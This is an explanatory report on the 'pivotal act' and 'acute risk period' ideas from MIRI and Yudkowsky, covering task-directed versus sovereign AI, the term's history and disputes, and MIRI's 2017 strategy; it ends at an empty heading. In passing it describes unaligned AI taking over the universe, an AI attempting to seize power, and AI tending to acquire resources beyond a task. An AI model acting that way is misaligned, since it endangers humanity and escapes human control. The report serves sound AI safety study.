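# Pivotal acts and the acute risk period

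## The problem the idea was meant to solve

In writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, a pivotal act is an action that makes a lasting change to the world, after which nobody can build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity. Such an act would end the acute risk period, in which several groups can build a dangerous AI and none can reliably make it safe. Both ideas come from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They respond to the problem that building a safe AI does not by itself stop anyone else from building an unsafe one.

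### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. This definition is loose because it doesn't specify which human or which tasks, and existing systems already beat people at some tasks while doing badly at others. The argument depends on the AI having a broad range of abilities and being able to act without constant supervision.

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many people who worry about AGI expect superintelligence to follow soon after it, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives several reasons. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. An AI can be given ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. An AI that can do AI research could also speed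 up its own improvement. As a precedent, MIRI cites the board game Go, in which programs went in about a year from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is weak evidence about science or politics, but it does suggest that AI progress doesn't naturally stop at human level.

An aligned AI reliably does what its developers intend, even when it is so powerful that nobody could undo its errors. When MIRI adopted the term in 2014, it meant a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, but in practice people there came to mean something closer to "aimable". In this later sense, an AI that does one job and stops without causing a disaster can count as aligned, even if it would be very bad at safeguarding humanity's future.

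An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Because the loss is permanent, people could not learn from the mistake and try again, as they can after an ordinary disaster.

### Three developers

Imagine three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, all close to building AGI. Alder is careful and spends an extra year on alignment. The work succeeds, so its AI does what the staff intend and keeps doing so as it grows more capable. The other two companies are not careful. Birch's managers think the danger is overblown, while Cedar's think it is real but that coming last would be worse.

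When Alder succeeds, very little changes for Birch. It has the same chips, engineers and code, and it now has proof that AGI is possible, which will probably help it raise money. If Birch was eight months away from an unaligned superintelligence, it still is. By the time Birch gets there, Alder's AI may have designed new drugs and made Alder enormously rich, but neither would stop Birch from building its own system.

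Alder could hand over its methods, but how much this helps depends on whether a developer can add safety to an existing design. MIRI's leaders and a few of their critics disagreed about this in October 2013, in a discussion recorded in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013). Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some random AGI project on the verge of destroying the world and showing it results that would make its AI safe, because the project would need to have worked with that level of concern from the start. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, added that the fastest route to AGI was probably a kludge of machine learning and narrower algorithms, with an architecture very different from one designed for safety. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, was less convinced. He saw it as a matter of degree, in which the more technical safety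 research people do in advance, the later in development they can apply it.

Alder might rescue Birch with a good enough manual if Steinhardt is right. But if Yudkowsky is right, Birch would have to throw away its AI and start again, while Cedar, close behind, would have no reason to wait.

Even if Birch does start again, Cedar still goes ahead. If Cedar gives in as well, a fourth company will eventually appear, because computing gets cheaper and knowledge spreads. Yudkowsky (2004) had already argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that advances in computing make it easier to destroy humanity. People stay safe only if every developer with the means either succeeds at alignment or holds off, because a single failure is enough for catastrophe.

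Alder might instead use its AI to guard the world against whatever Birch builds. This might work, but guarding the world against a rival superintelligence is a much bigger task than building an AI that is safe to run, and it happens only if someone at Alder decides to do it and has an AI capable of it.

### Sovereigns and tasks

Whether anyone at Alder has to make that decision depends on the kind of AI they have built. A sovereign AI pursues open-ended goals across the world on its own judgement, while a task-directed AGI carries out limited jobs that its operators set. The word "sovereign" comes from *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who called a task-directed system a "genie".

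A sovereign is an AI that looks after humanity's long-run interests everywhere. If Alder built one and got it right, the sovereign would have to stop Birch or Cedar if either was about to kill everyone, and nobody at Alder would need to plan how. For roughly a decade, Yudkowsky and MIRI had this sort of AI in mind.

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, as the AI's goal. He explains it in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* with an example. A friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator holds only lemonade. If you bring the lemonade, you are guessing what the friend would want if he knew what was in the refrigerator. CEV does something like this for everyone at once and about everything. The AI would do what existing humans would want if they knew all that it knew, could think as fast as it could and consider all the arguments, and understood themselves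 perfectly. It would act only so far as most people, improved in this way, would want the same things. Part of the attraction was that the programmers would not be imposing their own politics. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that the first, middle and last thing he had to say about "Friendly AI" was that programmers should not load an AI with their own list of good causes. "Friendly AI" was his older name for roughly what people now call aligned AI.

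CEV is also a terrible first project, as Yudkowsky came to stress. The AI would have to act autonomously on an open-ended goal that refers back to itself in odd ways. Phrases like "know more" or "extrapolate a human" seem to carry value judgements, so the builders might first need an AI that can learn what people mean when they speak, and then run CEV on top of that. They seem unlikely to get all of this right in the first smarter-than-human system.

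A task-directed AGI is a less demanding goal. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses the example of a machine that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing more. An AI that pursued the goal too hard might paint everything in sight so as to miss no car. It might choose white paint because white is cheaper and looks pink under pink light, or build self-replicating machines that carry on after the last car is done. The AI must not run over people standing nearby. It needs an abort button that also halts any machines it has released, and it should ask before it acquires new resources or develops new technology. Even this silly task has many requirements, and Yudkowsky calls the list preliminary.

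Arbital, a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed heavily, has an entry called *Task-directed AGI* that gives four reasons to think such a system would still be easier to build safely than a sovereign. The AI can ask its operators questions before and during the task. It needs only enough power for the task, so it does not need all-out self-improvement. The task is limited in space and time. And explaining "cure cancer" so that the AI does not kill the patients is hard, but probably less hard than explaining everything that people value. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky says the advantage of limited power is that the system never runs a dangerous search, whereas the builders of an unlimited system would have to make sure the search returned the right answer. He also concedes that good limits are hard to design. More power and efficiency are useful for almost any goal, so the designers would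 have to suppress the tendency to seek them throughout the system.

Arbital estimates that building a task-directed AGI instead of a sovereign might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The moral drawback is that operators of a task-directed AGI are tempted to misuse it for as long as they can give it orders, whereas the makers of a sovereign are tempted mostly during development, before they have any special power over other people.

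Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the change gained even that much. In the discussion beneath the Arbital entry, he argued that it added little safety and was a severe handicap, since humans would have to take part in every medium- and long-term decision, which would quickly become impractical. He thought it better to let the AI predict what instructions people would give. Its errors would mostly be harmless, because even a mediocre predictor would not predict that people would order their own deaths. Yudkowsky replied that this assumed the hard part was already done, which was to build an AI that could kill people only through a wrong prediction. Nobody had built such systems, so both men were arguing from intuition. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is a lot harder to build than an AI limited to specific tasks. But he gave some probability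 to the opposite case, in which nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all, and going on to build a sovereign adds perhaps 1%. In that case, retreating to limited tasks would avoid almost none of the difficulty.

### When the plan changed

In the October 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky was still talking about building Friendly AI. Civilization did not seem to him to be handling the problem, so the mission, as Open Philanthropy recorded his words, was "just go do it", though not necessarily in MIRI's basement. His technical worries were about designing a system that rewrites itself, where any self-modification could fail critically and permanently distort the system's purpose.

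Bostrom's book came out in July 2014. Yudkowsky's entry on task-directed AGI, which uses Bostrom's vocabulary, dates from June 2015. In March 2016 Yudkowsky wrote that MIRI and related organizations had "recently" become more interested in sponsoring technical work on task-directed systems. So his own thinking probably changed in 2014 or the first half of 2015. Some MIRI insiders remember the institute's plans changing closer to 2016, which roughly fits the March note.

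Two reasons for the change were the difficulty of CEV and a shortage of time. Yudkowsky wrote that CEV would make a good first target only if the concept proved simpler than it looks and AGI were unusually far away. If AGI was 20 years off or less, it seemed wiser to plan for a task-directed system and "some relatively simple pivotal act". Meanwhile deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on data, was making it plausible that developers could reach AGI by brute force, without much insight into how thinking works. That meant less time to prepare than MIRI had hoped for. CEV remained in the plan as a target for the second AI. The members of a project could agree on it in advance and turn to it once they were out of immediate danger.

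### What job would be enough

The move to limited AI brought back the problem that a sovereign would have handled for its builders. A task-directed AGI does its job and stops. By design, it leaves the rest of the world much as it was, including Birch and Cedar. If Alder uses its AGI to paint all the cars pink, everyone still dies eight months later. Curing cancer would be a far better use of the machine, but it wouldn't change when everyone dies. When someone at MIRI once suggested using an AI to earn billions of dollars, the answer was that it would have to do something much bigger.

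So Alder's staff have to pick the job themselves. It must be big enough that Birch and Cedar stop being a threat, but small enough for an AI that Alder can align. A bigger job tends to need a more powerful AI, which is harder to align. Yudkowsky calls a job that is big enough a "pivotal act", and by 2017 MIRI had built its public strategy around finding one that was also small enough.

### Who accepts the premise

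All of this assumes that Birch's AI would be a catastrophe. MIRI holds about the strongest form of that view. Its statement, last revised in December 2025, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares made the same case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which moved some outsiders. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had not seen the danger coming as early as they had, wrote in a blog post named after the book that the least he could do now was shift his beliefs towards theirs. Others accept the danger without being nearly certain of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years a reasonable figure to give governments, though in April 2024 he said that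 he really thought the existential risk was above 50%. Critics of the book answered in 2025 that the odds of everyone dying are low, though some of them still expect serious trouble that calls for global cooperation. In the 2013 conversation, Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, had already said he was skeptical that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because it used learned components that nobody could see into.

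The concept of a pivotal act depends on this premise. If a carelessly built superintelligence were just a bad product, Birch's launch would be an ordinary commercial event, and Alder would have no right to prevent it. The premise need not be as strong as MIRI's version, since a one-in-ten chance of everyone dying is already a good reason to want Birch stopped. But someone who thinks the chance is negligible, or who expects careless developers to build safe AI anyway, would see no acute risk period to end.

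## What the term "pivotal act" means

Yudkowsky defined pivotal acts in 2015 as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition appears in Arbital's *Pivotal act*, which is now also on the discussion forum LessWrong. It includes nothing about rival developers, a period of acute risk, or even AI. Alder's staff, who want a job for their AGI that will stop Birch and Cedar, mean something narrower. Most people who now use the term also mean something narrower, though they don't all narrow it in the same way.

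### Size, direction and permanence

Asking about the world a billion years from now sets aside every effect that wears off. Today's governments, currencies and languages will have vanished long before then, along with nearly everything anyone did to improve them. Whether humanity or its descendants survived, and what sort of civilization they built, could still matter. Yudkowsky calls these stakes "astronomical" because the fate of whole galaxies may depend on the outcome.

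A pivotal act must also make a large difference to how good the future is, because permanence alone is easy to achieve. If you sneeze on a bus today, you may slightly change who meets whom, and after enough generations everyone alive will be someone who would not otherwise have existed. That difference is permanent and in one way huge, but you have no reason to expect it to make the future better or worse.

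"Large" here means large as a share of all the value that the future could hold. For Yudkowsky, a prototypical pivotal act could plausibly decide, by itself, whether an AI achieves about 100% of that value or about 0%. On this scale, the effect of a vaccine that saves a hundred million lives may count as very small. He gives no cutoff. He admits that people wouldn't need to argue about which actions are pivotal if they could reliably quantify each one's effect, but he doubts that they can.

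People can also disagree about what counts as "positive". Someone who thinks the best future is a small, quiet civilization on one planet would classify actions differently from someone who wants to fill the galaxies, and the definition doesn't settle which of them is right. This seldom causes trouble in practice, since both want to prevent an unaligned AI from killing everyone.

A participant in the discussion under Johannes C. Mayer's *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023) pointed out that whether a plan is pivotal depends on both the plan and the world, so the planners can be wrong about whether it is pivotal. A team could carry out what it believed was a pivotal act and learn years later that it had changed very little.

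### Catastrophes and astronomically significant events

In Yudkowsky's vocabulary, the opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference a billion years later. This is slightly wider than the usual definition, which requires a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, because a permanent loss of a third would presumably count as large. The standard example is an unaligned AI taking over the universe, which meets both definitions. If thousands of robotic cars ran over pedestrians in one day, that would not be an existential catastrophe under either definition, because humanity would recover.

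Pivotal acts and existential catastrophes make up the "astronomically significant events", or "a-events". The term is useful when nobody knows whether an event would be good or bad. For example, if something permanently prevented anyone from building superintelligence, no superintelligence could kill people, but people would also lose whatever an aligned one might have done for them. This would be an a-event whichever effect mattered more.

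### The change of November 2021

For its first six years, the Arbital entry used "pivotal" for any event, good or bad, that would make a large difference a billion years later. Its first example was an unaligned AI taking over the universe. Yudkowsky compared a pivotal event to upsetting a gameboard. Such an event could settle a win or a loss, drastically change the odds, or change the conditions that would later determine the outcome.

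In November 2021, people on LessWrong discussed whether launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth would be pivotal. Yudkowsky thought it would not be, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, explained the special meaning of the word, quoting the Arbital entry and then complaining about it.

In the conversations Bensinger had seen, people who said "pivotal" were usually asking about good acts that would end the acute risk period. The old definition also covered ways of destroying the world, which made their questions ambiguous. If someone asked how hard pivotal acts tend to be, his answer would depend heavily on whether those counted, because destroying the world seemed to him drastically easier than saving it. He often needed a short name for ways of saving the world and rarely needed one that covered both.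 Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good acts, but few people used it, and Bensinger thought it still made two opposite things sound alike.

Yudkowsky agreed to a change, and on 16 November Bensinger edited the entry so that "pivotal" covers only good events. The edited entry also discourages using both "pivotal event" for the wider category and "pivotal catastrophe" for the bad half of it.

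The edit also dropped the part of the old summary under which any event that changed the conditions for winning or losing qualified. The new summary includes only events that "decisively settle a win, or drastically increase the probability of a win". For example, if one government took over all AI development worldwide, that would certainly change the conditions, but it would no longer clearly qualify if nobody could say whether the government would be more careful than the companies.

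People still occasionally use the older meaning. Issa Rice, who keeps a public wiki of notes, only guesses at the meaning in an entry titled *Pivotal act*, and lists as a point to clarify whether the term is just for "good" actors or also includes destroying the world. In 2023 one of Mayer's readers imagined an AI that tries to seize power, narrowly fails and frightens governments into a lasting ban. The reader added that if the AI succeeded instead, the event would be "pivotal in an even more destructive sense". Under the edited definition, that event would be a catastrophe rather than a pivotal act.

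### Four senses

Even among people who agree that a pivotal act has to be good, the term has at least four meanings.

| Sense | What the action must do | What you would need to know to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Billion-year | Make a large positive difference a billion years later | How the far future goes with the action and without it |
| Winning | Settle a win for humanity, or drastically raise its probability | The odds before and after |
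| Prevention | Leave no one able to build an unsafe AGI | Who still has the means to build one |
| Delay | Put off AGI by some years | When AGI would otherwise have arrived |

The billion-year sense covers the widest range of subjects. Suppose astronomers find an asteroid big enough to kill everyone, and engineers deflect it. If humanity then survives everything else, the engineers have made about as large a positive difference as anyone could, even though they did nothing about Birch.

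Curing ageing is a less clear case. Some of the people it saved might still be alive in a billion years, if anyone is, and it would matter enormously to them. But a civilization that survived would probably find the cure anyway, perhaps a few decades later, and the people who died in the meantime would be a small fraction of everyone who ever lived. So the cure passes the billion-year test if "large" means large by today's standards, but probably fails if it means a large share of all possible value. It certainly fails the prevention test, because it wouldn't stop Birch's engineers from finishing their AI.

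In one Arbital example of the winning sense, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. These "uploads" could do nearly two centuries of work on alignment in a week. That would greatly improve humanity's chances, so it counts as pivotal in this sense. But on the day they start work, Birch can still build whatever it likes, and the uploads might never find a solution.

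The same example shows how the winning sense differs from the billion-year sense. Suppose the uploads raise humanity's chance of survival from one in five to four in five, but humanity is unlucky and loses anyway. The uploads count as pivotal in the winning sense because they changed the odds drastically, but not in the billion-year sense, because nobody is better off a billion years later. People choosing a plan can only go by the odds, so the winning sense is the more usable version of Yudkowsky's idea.

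When Yudkowsky writes about strategy, he means something closer to prevention. Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) quotes Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* on doing something to the world that "prevents any other AGI from coming into existence". Yudkowsky argues that this takes a lot of power, and that nothing that can do it is safe merely because it is weak. Critch, an AI researcher wary of such plans, describes a pivotal act more loosely, as a single large act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one.

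For Mayer, too, the main requirement is that the act prevents a misaligned AGI. Mayer would count even eating ten bananas in 60 seconds if that did it. Yudkowsky's description is stricter because it requires preventing any other AGI, not only a misaligned one. Mayer imagines an article so clear and catchy that everyone who reads it understands alignment too well to build a misaligned AGI by accident. Companies could still build AGI after reading it, so the article wouldn't meet Yudkowsky's description, but it would meet Mayer's requirement provided that nobody built a misaligned AGI on purpose.

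Mayer also counts uploading a human as a pivotal act, because it would very probably soon lead to a world in which no misaligned AGI can arise. Counting such acts starts to merge the prevention sense with the winning sense. The remaining difference is the period when a good outcome has become likely but someone like Birch could still ruin it.

No one uses the term for killing everyone, though that would also prevent unsafe AGI, and since a November 2021 edit Arbital's definition has covered only good acts. It is less clear whether an act must buy ample time to count as pivotal. In October 2024, a post by Thomas Cederborg that appears on LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* page argued that an AI that shut down every competing AI project might not buy much time. The post's title used "pivotal act AI" as shorthand for such an AI, and a reader objected that an act that doesn't buy ample time isn't pivotal.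 Another reader replied that Arbital counts the example of the uploaded researchers as pivotal, even though they might not have ample time.

Cederborg changed the title anyway and later gave a different reason. Calling the shutdown a pivotal act would have implied that it was good, and Cederborg wanted to leave that open. With the rivals gone, whoever was left might succeed in building a sovereign AI and give it a terrible goal, with results worse than extinction.

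The delay sense is the loosest, and beginners may well meet it first. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, part of an introductory guide by volunteers and specialists, contrasts Yudkowsky's more specific meaning with the typical one, in which someone uses powerful AI to act unilaterally with the aim of significantly reducing existential risk from AI. Usually this means slowing AI progress a lot or limiting who can build dangerous systems. Whether the act needs an AI or a single actor is a separate dispute. Because the typical definition refers to the act's aim, a well-meant attempt that achieved nothing could still qualify.

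The guide adds that, as the term is typically used, even a human attack on one AI lab might be a pivotal act. Saboteurs might set Birch back two years, but Cedar would carry on as before, and Birch would eventually resume its work. The attack would therefore pass the delay test at most, and it would hardly pass even that test if Cedar were only a month behind Birch.

Unless otherwise noted, this report uses "pivotal act" from here on in the prevention sense, to mean an action that leaves humanity alive with good prospects and after which no one can build an unsafe AGI. This is the meaning that fits Alder's problem. It is also easier to check than the billion-year sense, since one can ask who still has the chips, knowledge and freedom to build.

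### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

Yudkowsky introduced "pivotal act" as a guarded term, meaning that he asked people not to stretch its definition because he expected them to want to. Arbital's separate entry on the *guarded definition* gives an example. Alice argues that shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are a case of natural selection, since everything happens in nature, and that a program on evolutionary biology ought to fund her study of them. Bob and his colleagues respond by coining "ecologically natural selection" for things like birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, Bob has to invent another term, which she can stretch in the same way.

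Under this entry's rule, Alice's last move is "an unusually strong discourtesy". A new case belongs under a guarded term only if it very clearly fits the definition and the people who wanted the guard agree that it does. This gives whoever coined the term a great deal of say over what it covers.

Alice wanted a grant, and much of Yudkowsky's worry about "pivotal" also concerns money. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher could try to describe an AI that can rewrite itself and provably keep the same goals, but this is frightening to take on because they may get nowhere. They could instead write a paper on how robotic vehicles will put truckers out of work, which they know how to finish.

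A researcher who picks the trucking paper can still argue to the funder that unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile to one another and so make an AI arms race harder to prevent. None of these steps is absurd, but truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth, and growth is only one of many influences on how countries get along, so the effect on an arms race is minute. Yudkowsky calls this a bait and switch, in which extinction gets the funder interested but the money goes to something else.

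Yudkowsky guards the definition of "pivotal" to keep it from being stretched to cover almost any respectable project. Almost all of these projects add a little to some large pool of good things, such as mathematical knowledge or friendliness between nations, and AI safety may depend a little on that pool. If that were enough to make work pivotal, funders would end up paying for research that universities would have done anyway. He wants funders to ask whether the work would change the game, and to give no credit for indirect effects it might have.

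He concedes that the harder project may be too hard. He argues that even then, the trucking paper would be a good use of the money only if no other neglected, workable project would have a larger effect. The argument is sound, but it depends on funders being able to recognize a game-changing project without solid numbers, and a persuasive grant writer can exploit their guesses about that too.

### How the meaning drifted

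People used the term loosely anyway. In June 2022 Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, complained about this in a post titled *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. Raemon had only started hearing the term in 2020, and saw it spread quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers in late 2021. Most people seemed to have worked out the meaning from context without reading the definition. By then some were using it for "things that delay AGI for a few years or decades".

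Raemon had his own objections to Yudkowsky's definition, but thought that anyone who argued with people around MIRI without reading it might end up confused. One commenter replied that a delay can be enough if it comes with a plan for turning the extra years into a lasting solution. Another had already raised this in person with people who used the term loosely for a delay alone, and they seemed not to have realized that they also needed such a plan.

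In 2023, Mayer complained about a different misreading, in which many people took a pivotal act to mean some dystopian scheme where a group uses AGI to take over the world. They objected that nobody should let a powerful AI loose, as though that were what made an act pivotal. Mayer replied that a pivotal act doesn't require taking over the world as such, though preventing misaligned AGI does require a lot of control over the world. One reader thanked Mayer for the explanation but still wasn't sure how a pivotal act differed from taking control of the world and using that control to stop anyone from ending it. Rice's guesses at the meaning also start with one entity taking over the world.

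So the term has come to mean something weaker to some people and something more sinister to others, but it is still in use. In August 2025, Otto Barten proposed what he called a better version of the pivotal act. LessWrong lists his post alongside Mayer's and Raemon's.

### Objections to the guard

Several people who replied to Raemon blamed the words themselves. "Pivotal" and "act" are ordinary English words, so readers think they understand the phrase before anyone has defined it. One commenter said it sounded like something a journalist or literature professor might make up, and that it invited hyperbolic use. For future concepts, the commenter recommended starting with an obviously temporary name, settling the definition, and then deriving a dull, specific term from it. For this concept, that might give "gigayear benefit", which people could shorten to "gigyben". The commenter admitted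 that "gigyben" was terrible, and didn't suggest renaming pivotal acts this late.

Someone else preferred acronyms, since nobody was using "CIA" for anything before they heard of the agency. A critic objected that they already had trouble telling apart organizations with similar acronyms. Another commenter thought the whole effort was doomed, because jargon always drifts and clashes with other uses. They suggested using more words, and explaining at the start of a post that "pivotal act" has its technical meaning there. This is probably the most practical advice in the thread, because it takes one sentence and works even on readers who have never heard of guarded terms.

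The rule about discourtesy annoyed one reader enough to stop reading. They had opened the Arbital entry because Raemon urged everyone to, and they objected that an author can't just declare something rude, because rudeness depends on wider social agreement and hardly anyone had heard of guarded terms. They also complained that the entry presents many synonyms and discouraged terms as though they had a long history, and that it refers to what "AI alignment researchers" say. The reader was about 95% sure this meant half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The entry felt to them like an attempt, though perhaps not a deliberate one, to control how others think about the subject, and they decided to keep using "pivotal act" the way other people did.

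Others found this reaction excessive. One of them pointed out that Yudkowsky had written the entry as a sort of private textbook, on a site that never got past its test stage, and that Raemon had shared it with LessWrong's readers. The term was in circulation only because Yudkowsky thought the idea important, so it seemed strange to refuse to learn what he meant by it. Someone else asked how a field could ever have precise terms if the surrounding politics could blur their meaning. A milder suggestion was to drop the talk of discourtesy and ask readers to keep to the definition and to ask others to do the same.

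The annoyed reader was right about manners, because Yudkowsky can't put strangers under an obligation by announcing one. He can tell people what he means by a phrase, and anyone who ignores this will misread him. The entry's history also supports the reader. When Bensinger found in 2021 that people around him were using "pivotal" only for good events, he changed the definition to match instead of asking them to stop, and Yudkowsky let him.

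One commenter wanted people to stop using the term, even in its proper sense. The commenter argued that it divides actions sharply into pivotal ones and the rest, when they fall on a continuum, and that it encourages people to dream up heroic deeds. By contrast, engineers make a nuclear power plant safe mostly by adding layers of protection throughout the system. Someone else replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that no smooth process will take humanity from 2022 to a good future without major deliberate actions along the way. A third person was unsure about the concept but thought that people who disliked it should avoid the word rather than dilute its meaning. This person wrote that there are many vague plans that sound helpful, and that someone could combine a lot of them and still not have left the acute risk period.

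## The acute risk period: what it is and what would end it

The acute risk period is the time when several actors can build AGI, each attempt carries a substantial chance of existential catastrophe, and nothing reliably stops anyone from trying.

An acute risk period requires all of these conditions at once. If Alder were the only company that could build AGI, its decision to wait would keep everyone safe until someone else caught up. If AGI were harmless, nobody would need to stop Birch. And if inspectors could find and shut down every unsafe project, Birch's carelessness would cost it money but harm no one else.

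### Its start and its end

Taken literally, the definition means that the acute risk period starts when a second independent developer becomes able to build an AGI that could kill everyone. People could easily miss that moment, because developers don't know exactly what they can build until they have built it, and they don't tell outsiders everything they know.

The acute risk period ends when any part of its definition permanently stops being true. AGI might go out of reach, perhaps because nobody can get the chips. Alignment might become so cheap and easy that even Cedar gets it right. Or someone might become able to stop every unsafe project. The period also ends if one of the attempts kills everyone. If Birch launches its AI and it happens to be harmless, the period continues, because Cedar's attempt is still just as dangerous.

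If humanity survives the acute risk period, it enters the stable period, in which people can make long-run decisions without the pressure of imminent catastrophe. There could still be wars, recessions and bad governments in the stable period, as long as none of them threatened to wipe out humanity before it had decided what to do with its future.

LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period*, a wiki entry that its author calls a stub, uses the term for the entire period of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization. Nuclear war counts as well as AGI, so by this definition the period probably began during the Cold War. It ends only when humanity is technologically mature and has spread so far across the stars that no single act could kill everyone. Even if someone prevented all unsafe AGI tomorrow, the period might last thousands more years in this sense. People discussing pivotal acts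 usually use the term in a narrower sense, which comes from MIRI.

### MIRI's chain of 2017

The fullest account of where the acute risk period fits into a larger picture is in MIRI (2017), an appeal to donors to fund about ten new research staff. In it, MIRI explained what it thought would have to happen for the long-run future to go well. It started from a good outcome, asked what would most likely lead to it, and repeated the question until it reached something people could do right away.

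MIRI wanted humanity to work out the best possible long-run future, taking all sentient beings into account, and then bring it about. It admitted that anyone could say very little with confidence about what that future would look like. Anyone who rushed to lock in an answer would probably make catastrophic mistakes, both in picturing the goal and in carrying it out.

So humanity needs a stable period to think. Decision-makers might use it to improve their judgement, and researchers to solve alignment for fully autonomous systems, the kind Bostrom called sovereigns. CEV, once the plan for the first AI, belongs at this stage. But nobody can think calmly while Birch and Cedar are racing, so the acute risk period has to end first.

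MIRI expected that ending the acute risk period would take some new risk-mitigating technology. It had several in mind but named none, and one reader who asked could only guess at examples such as emulating human brains on computers or making people more intelligent. MIRI thought the most likely way to get such a technology soon enough was to have a task-directed AGI develop it. It expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could end the period. It also thought a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks would be enough, if anyone could use early AGI safely at all.

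The system that did these jobs would be a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned AGI with only the capabilities it needs to end the period. MIRI thought alignment would be very hard and that each extra capability would make it much harder.

Such a system would probably come from an unusual kind of organization, which MIRI called "operationally adequate". MIRI gave seven requirements for this kind of organization, including strong security, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good and a heavy emphasis on alignment. The organization would need a big enough lead over its rivals to spend a lot of time on safety. MIRI didn't believe any existing project met all the requirements.

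While building their system, the developers would also have to understand which problems each part was working on and how the parts fitted together, much as security experts can explain why a well-made program has no unforeseen weaknesses. They would have to refuse any change that made the system harder to follow. Many designs would make this impossible, so the last requirement in the chain is that leading researchers deliberately choose approaches to AGI that are relatively easy to understand and align. MIRI did not expect developers to be able to align most other approaches afterwards without delays of several years.

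Each link is only the most likely way of reaching the one before it, so the whole chain can be unlikely even if every link is likely. Seven links connect the good future to the choice of design. If each had an 80% chance of being the route taken, given the links before it, the whole chain would have a chance of about 21%. MIRI gave no such figures, but it thought that less likely routes to a good outcome also deserved some of the world's effort.

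The list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if the future went well. At least two readers mistook it for MIRI's own work plan and thought MIRI meant to build an AGI itself. MIRI's research concerned only the last link, because MIRI hoped to help other developers pick designs they could align.

Other readers took "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little safety work as they could get away with before launching. Bensinger corrected this in a note that MIRI added to the post. He explained that developers should make alignment their top priority, over-engineer the system for safety, and give it as few capabilities as the job allows. Limiting capabilities leaves fewer things to align and fewer places where something can go wrong. Developers still need to do the safety work, because the system may turn out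 much smarter than they intended, and it should fail safely if it does.

### Why the danger comes first

The middle of the chain contains an argument that people can accept or reject without believing anything about AGI projects. It runs as follows:

1. Nobody yet knows what the best long-run future would be, or how to bring it about.
2. People who make irreversible decisions about the long-run future under strong time pressure will probably get them catastrophically wrong.
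3. As long as the acute risk period lasts, everyone is under strong time pressure.
4. People can end the period without first settling the long-run future.

It follows that humanity should end the danger first and settle its future afterwards. The argument works only if humanity can end the danger without also settling its future, and MIRI took for granted that it can.

The attraction of CEV was that people might not have to know what the best future is if they could build an AI that works it out for them. In an online discussion of MIRI's chain, one researcher suggested that this could even be easier than getting an AI to follow an instruction like "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects", because the goals of an agent ought to have a fairly short mathematical description, while the word "undesirable" covers an enormous amount. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has humanity's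 goals written down, and that extracting them with training data from weak, safe systems would be much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

MIRI's side gave a more cautious reply, conceding that the limited task might turn out harder than CEV but arguing that nobody could realistically get CEV running within a few months or years of learning to build AGI. They added that if both were rushed and only 95% right, CEV could lead to far more suffering than the limited system. This seems the better argument for the two steps, since it doesn't depend on knowing which problem is harder in the abstract.

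The claim that haste leads to catastrophe depends on the decisions being "irreversible". People who write a constitution in a hurry can include a clause for amending it, so they can correct their mistakes later. Surgeons and pilots often decide well in seconds, but they have trained for emergencies that other people have faced many times, and nobody has ever had to settle the future of the whole species. MIRI offered no evidence for the claim beyond its own expectation, though that expectation is reasonable.

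The time pressure depends on how quickly the danger arrives. MIRI wrote of a significant chance of catastrophe "over the next few decades", which is urgent by historical standards but still leaves time for a long discussion. If the same total risk were spread over many centuries, some people could guard against it while others worked on the long-run future, and the order of the two tasks would hardly matter.

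The most doubtful part is the assumption that people can end the danger without also settling the long-run future. Shutting down every unsafe AGI project in the world is itself an enormous and possibly irreversible decision, and someone would have to make it under the same time pressure that is supposed to ruin such decisions. The best answer is that a shutdown decides much less than a sovereign AI pursuing fixed goals would, because the world could still become almost anything afterward. Even so, anyone powerful enough to end the period might be powerful enough to settle the long-run future alone, and might prefer that to stepping back. MIRI's chain deals with this by requiring trustworthy command, so the argument depends a good deal on the character of a few people.

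### Three months to two years

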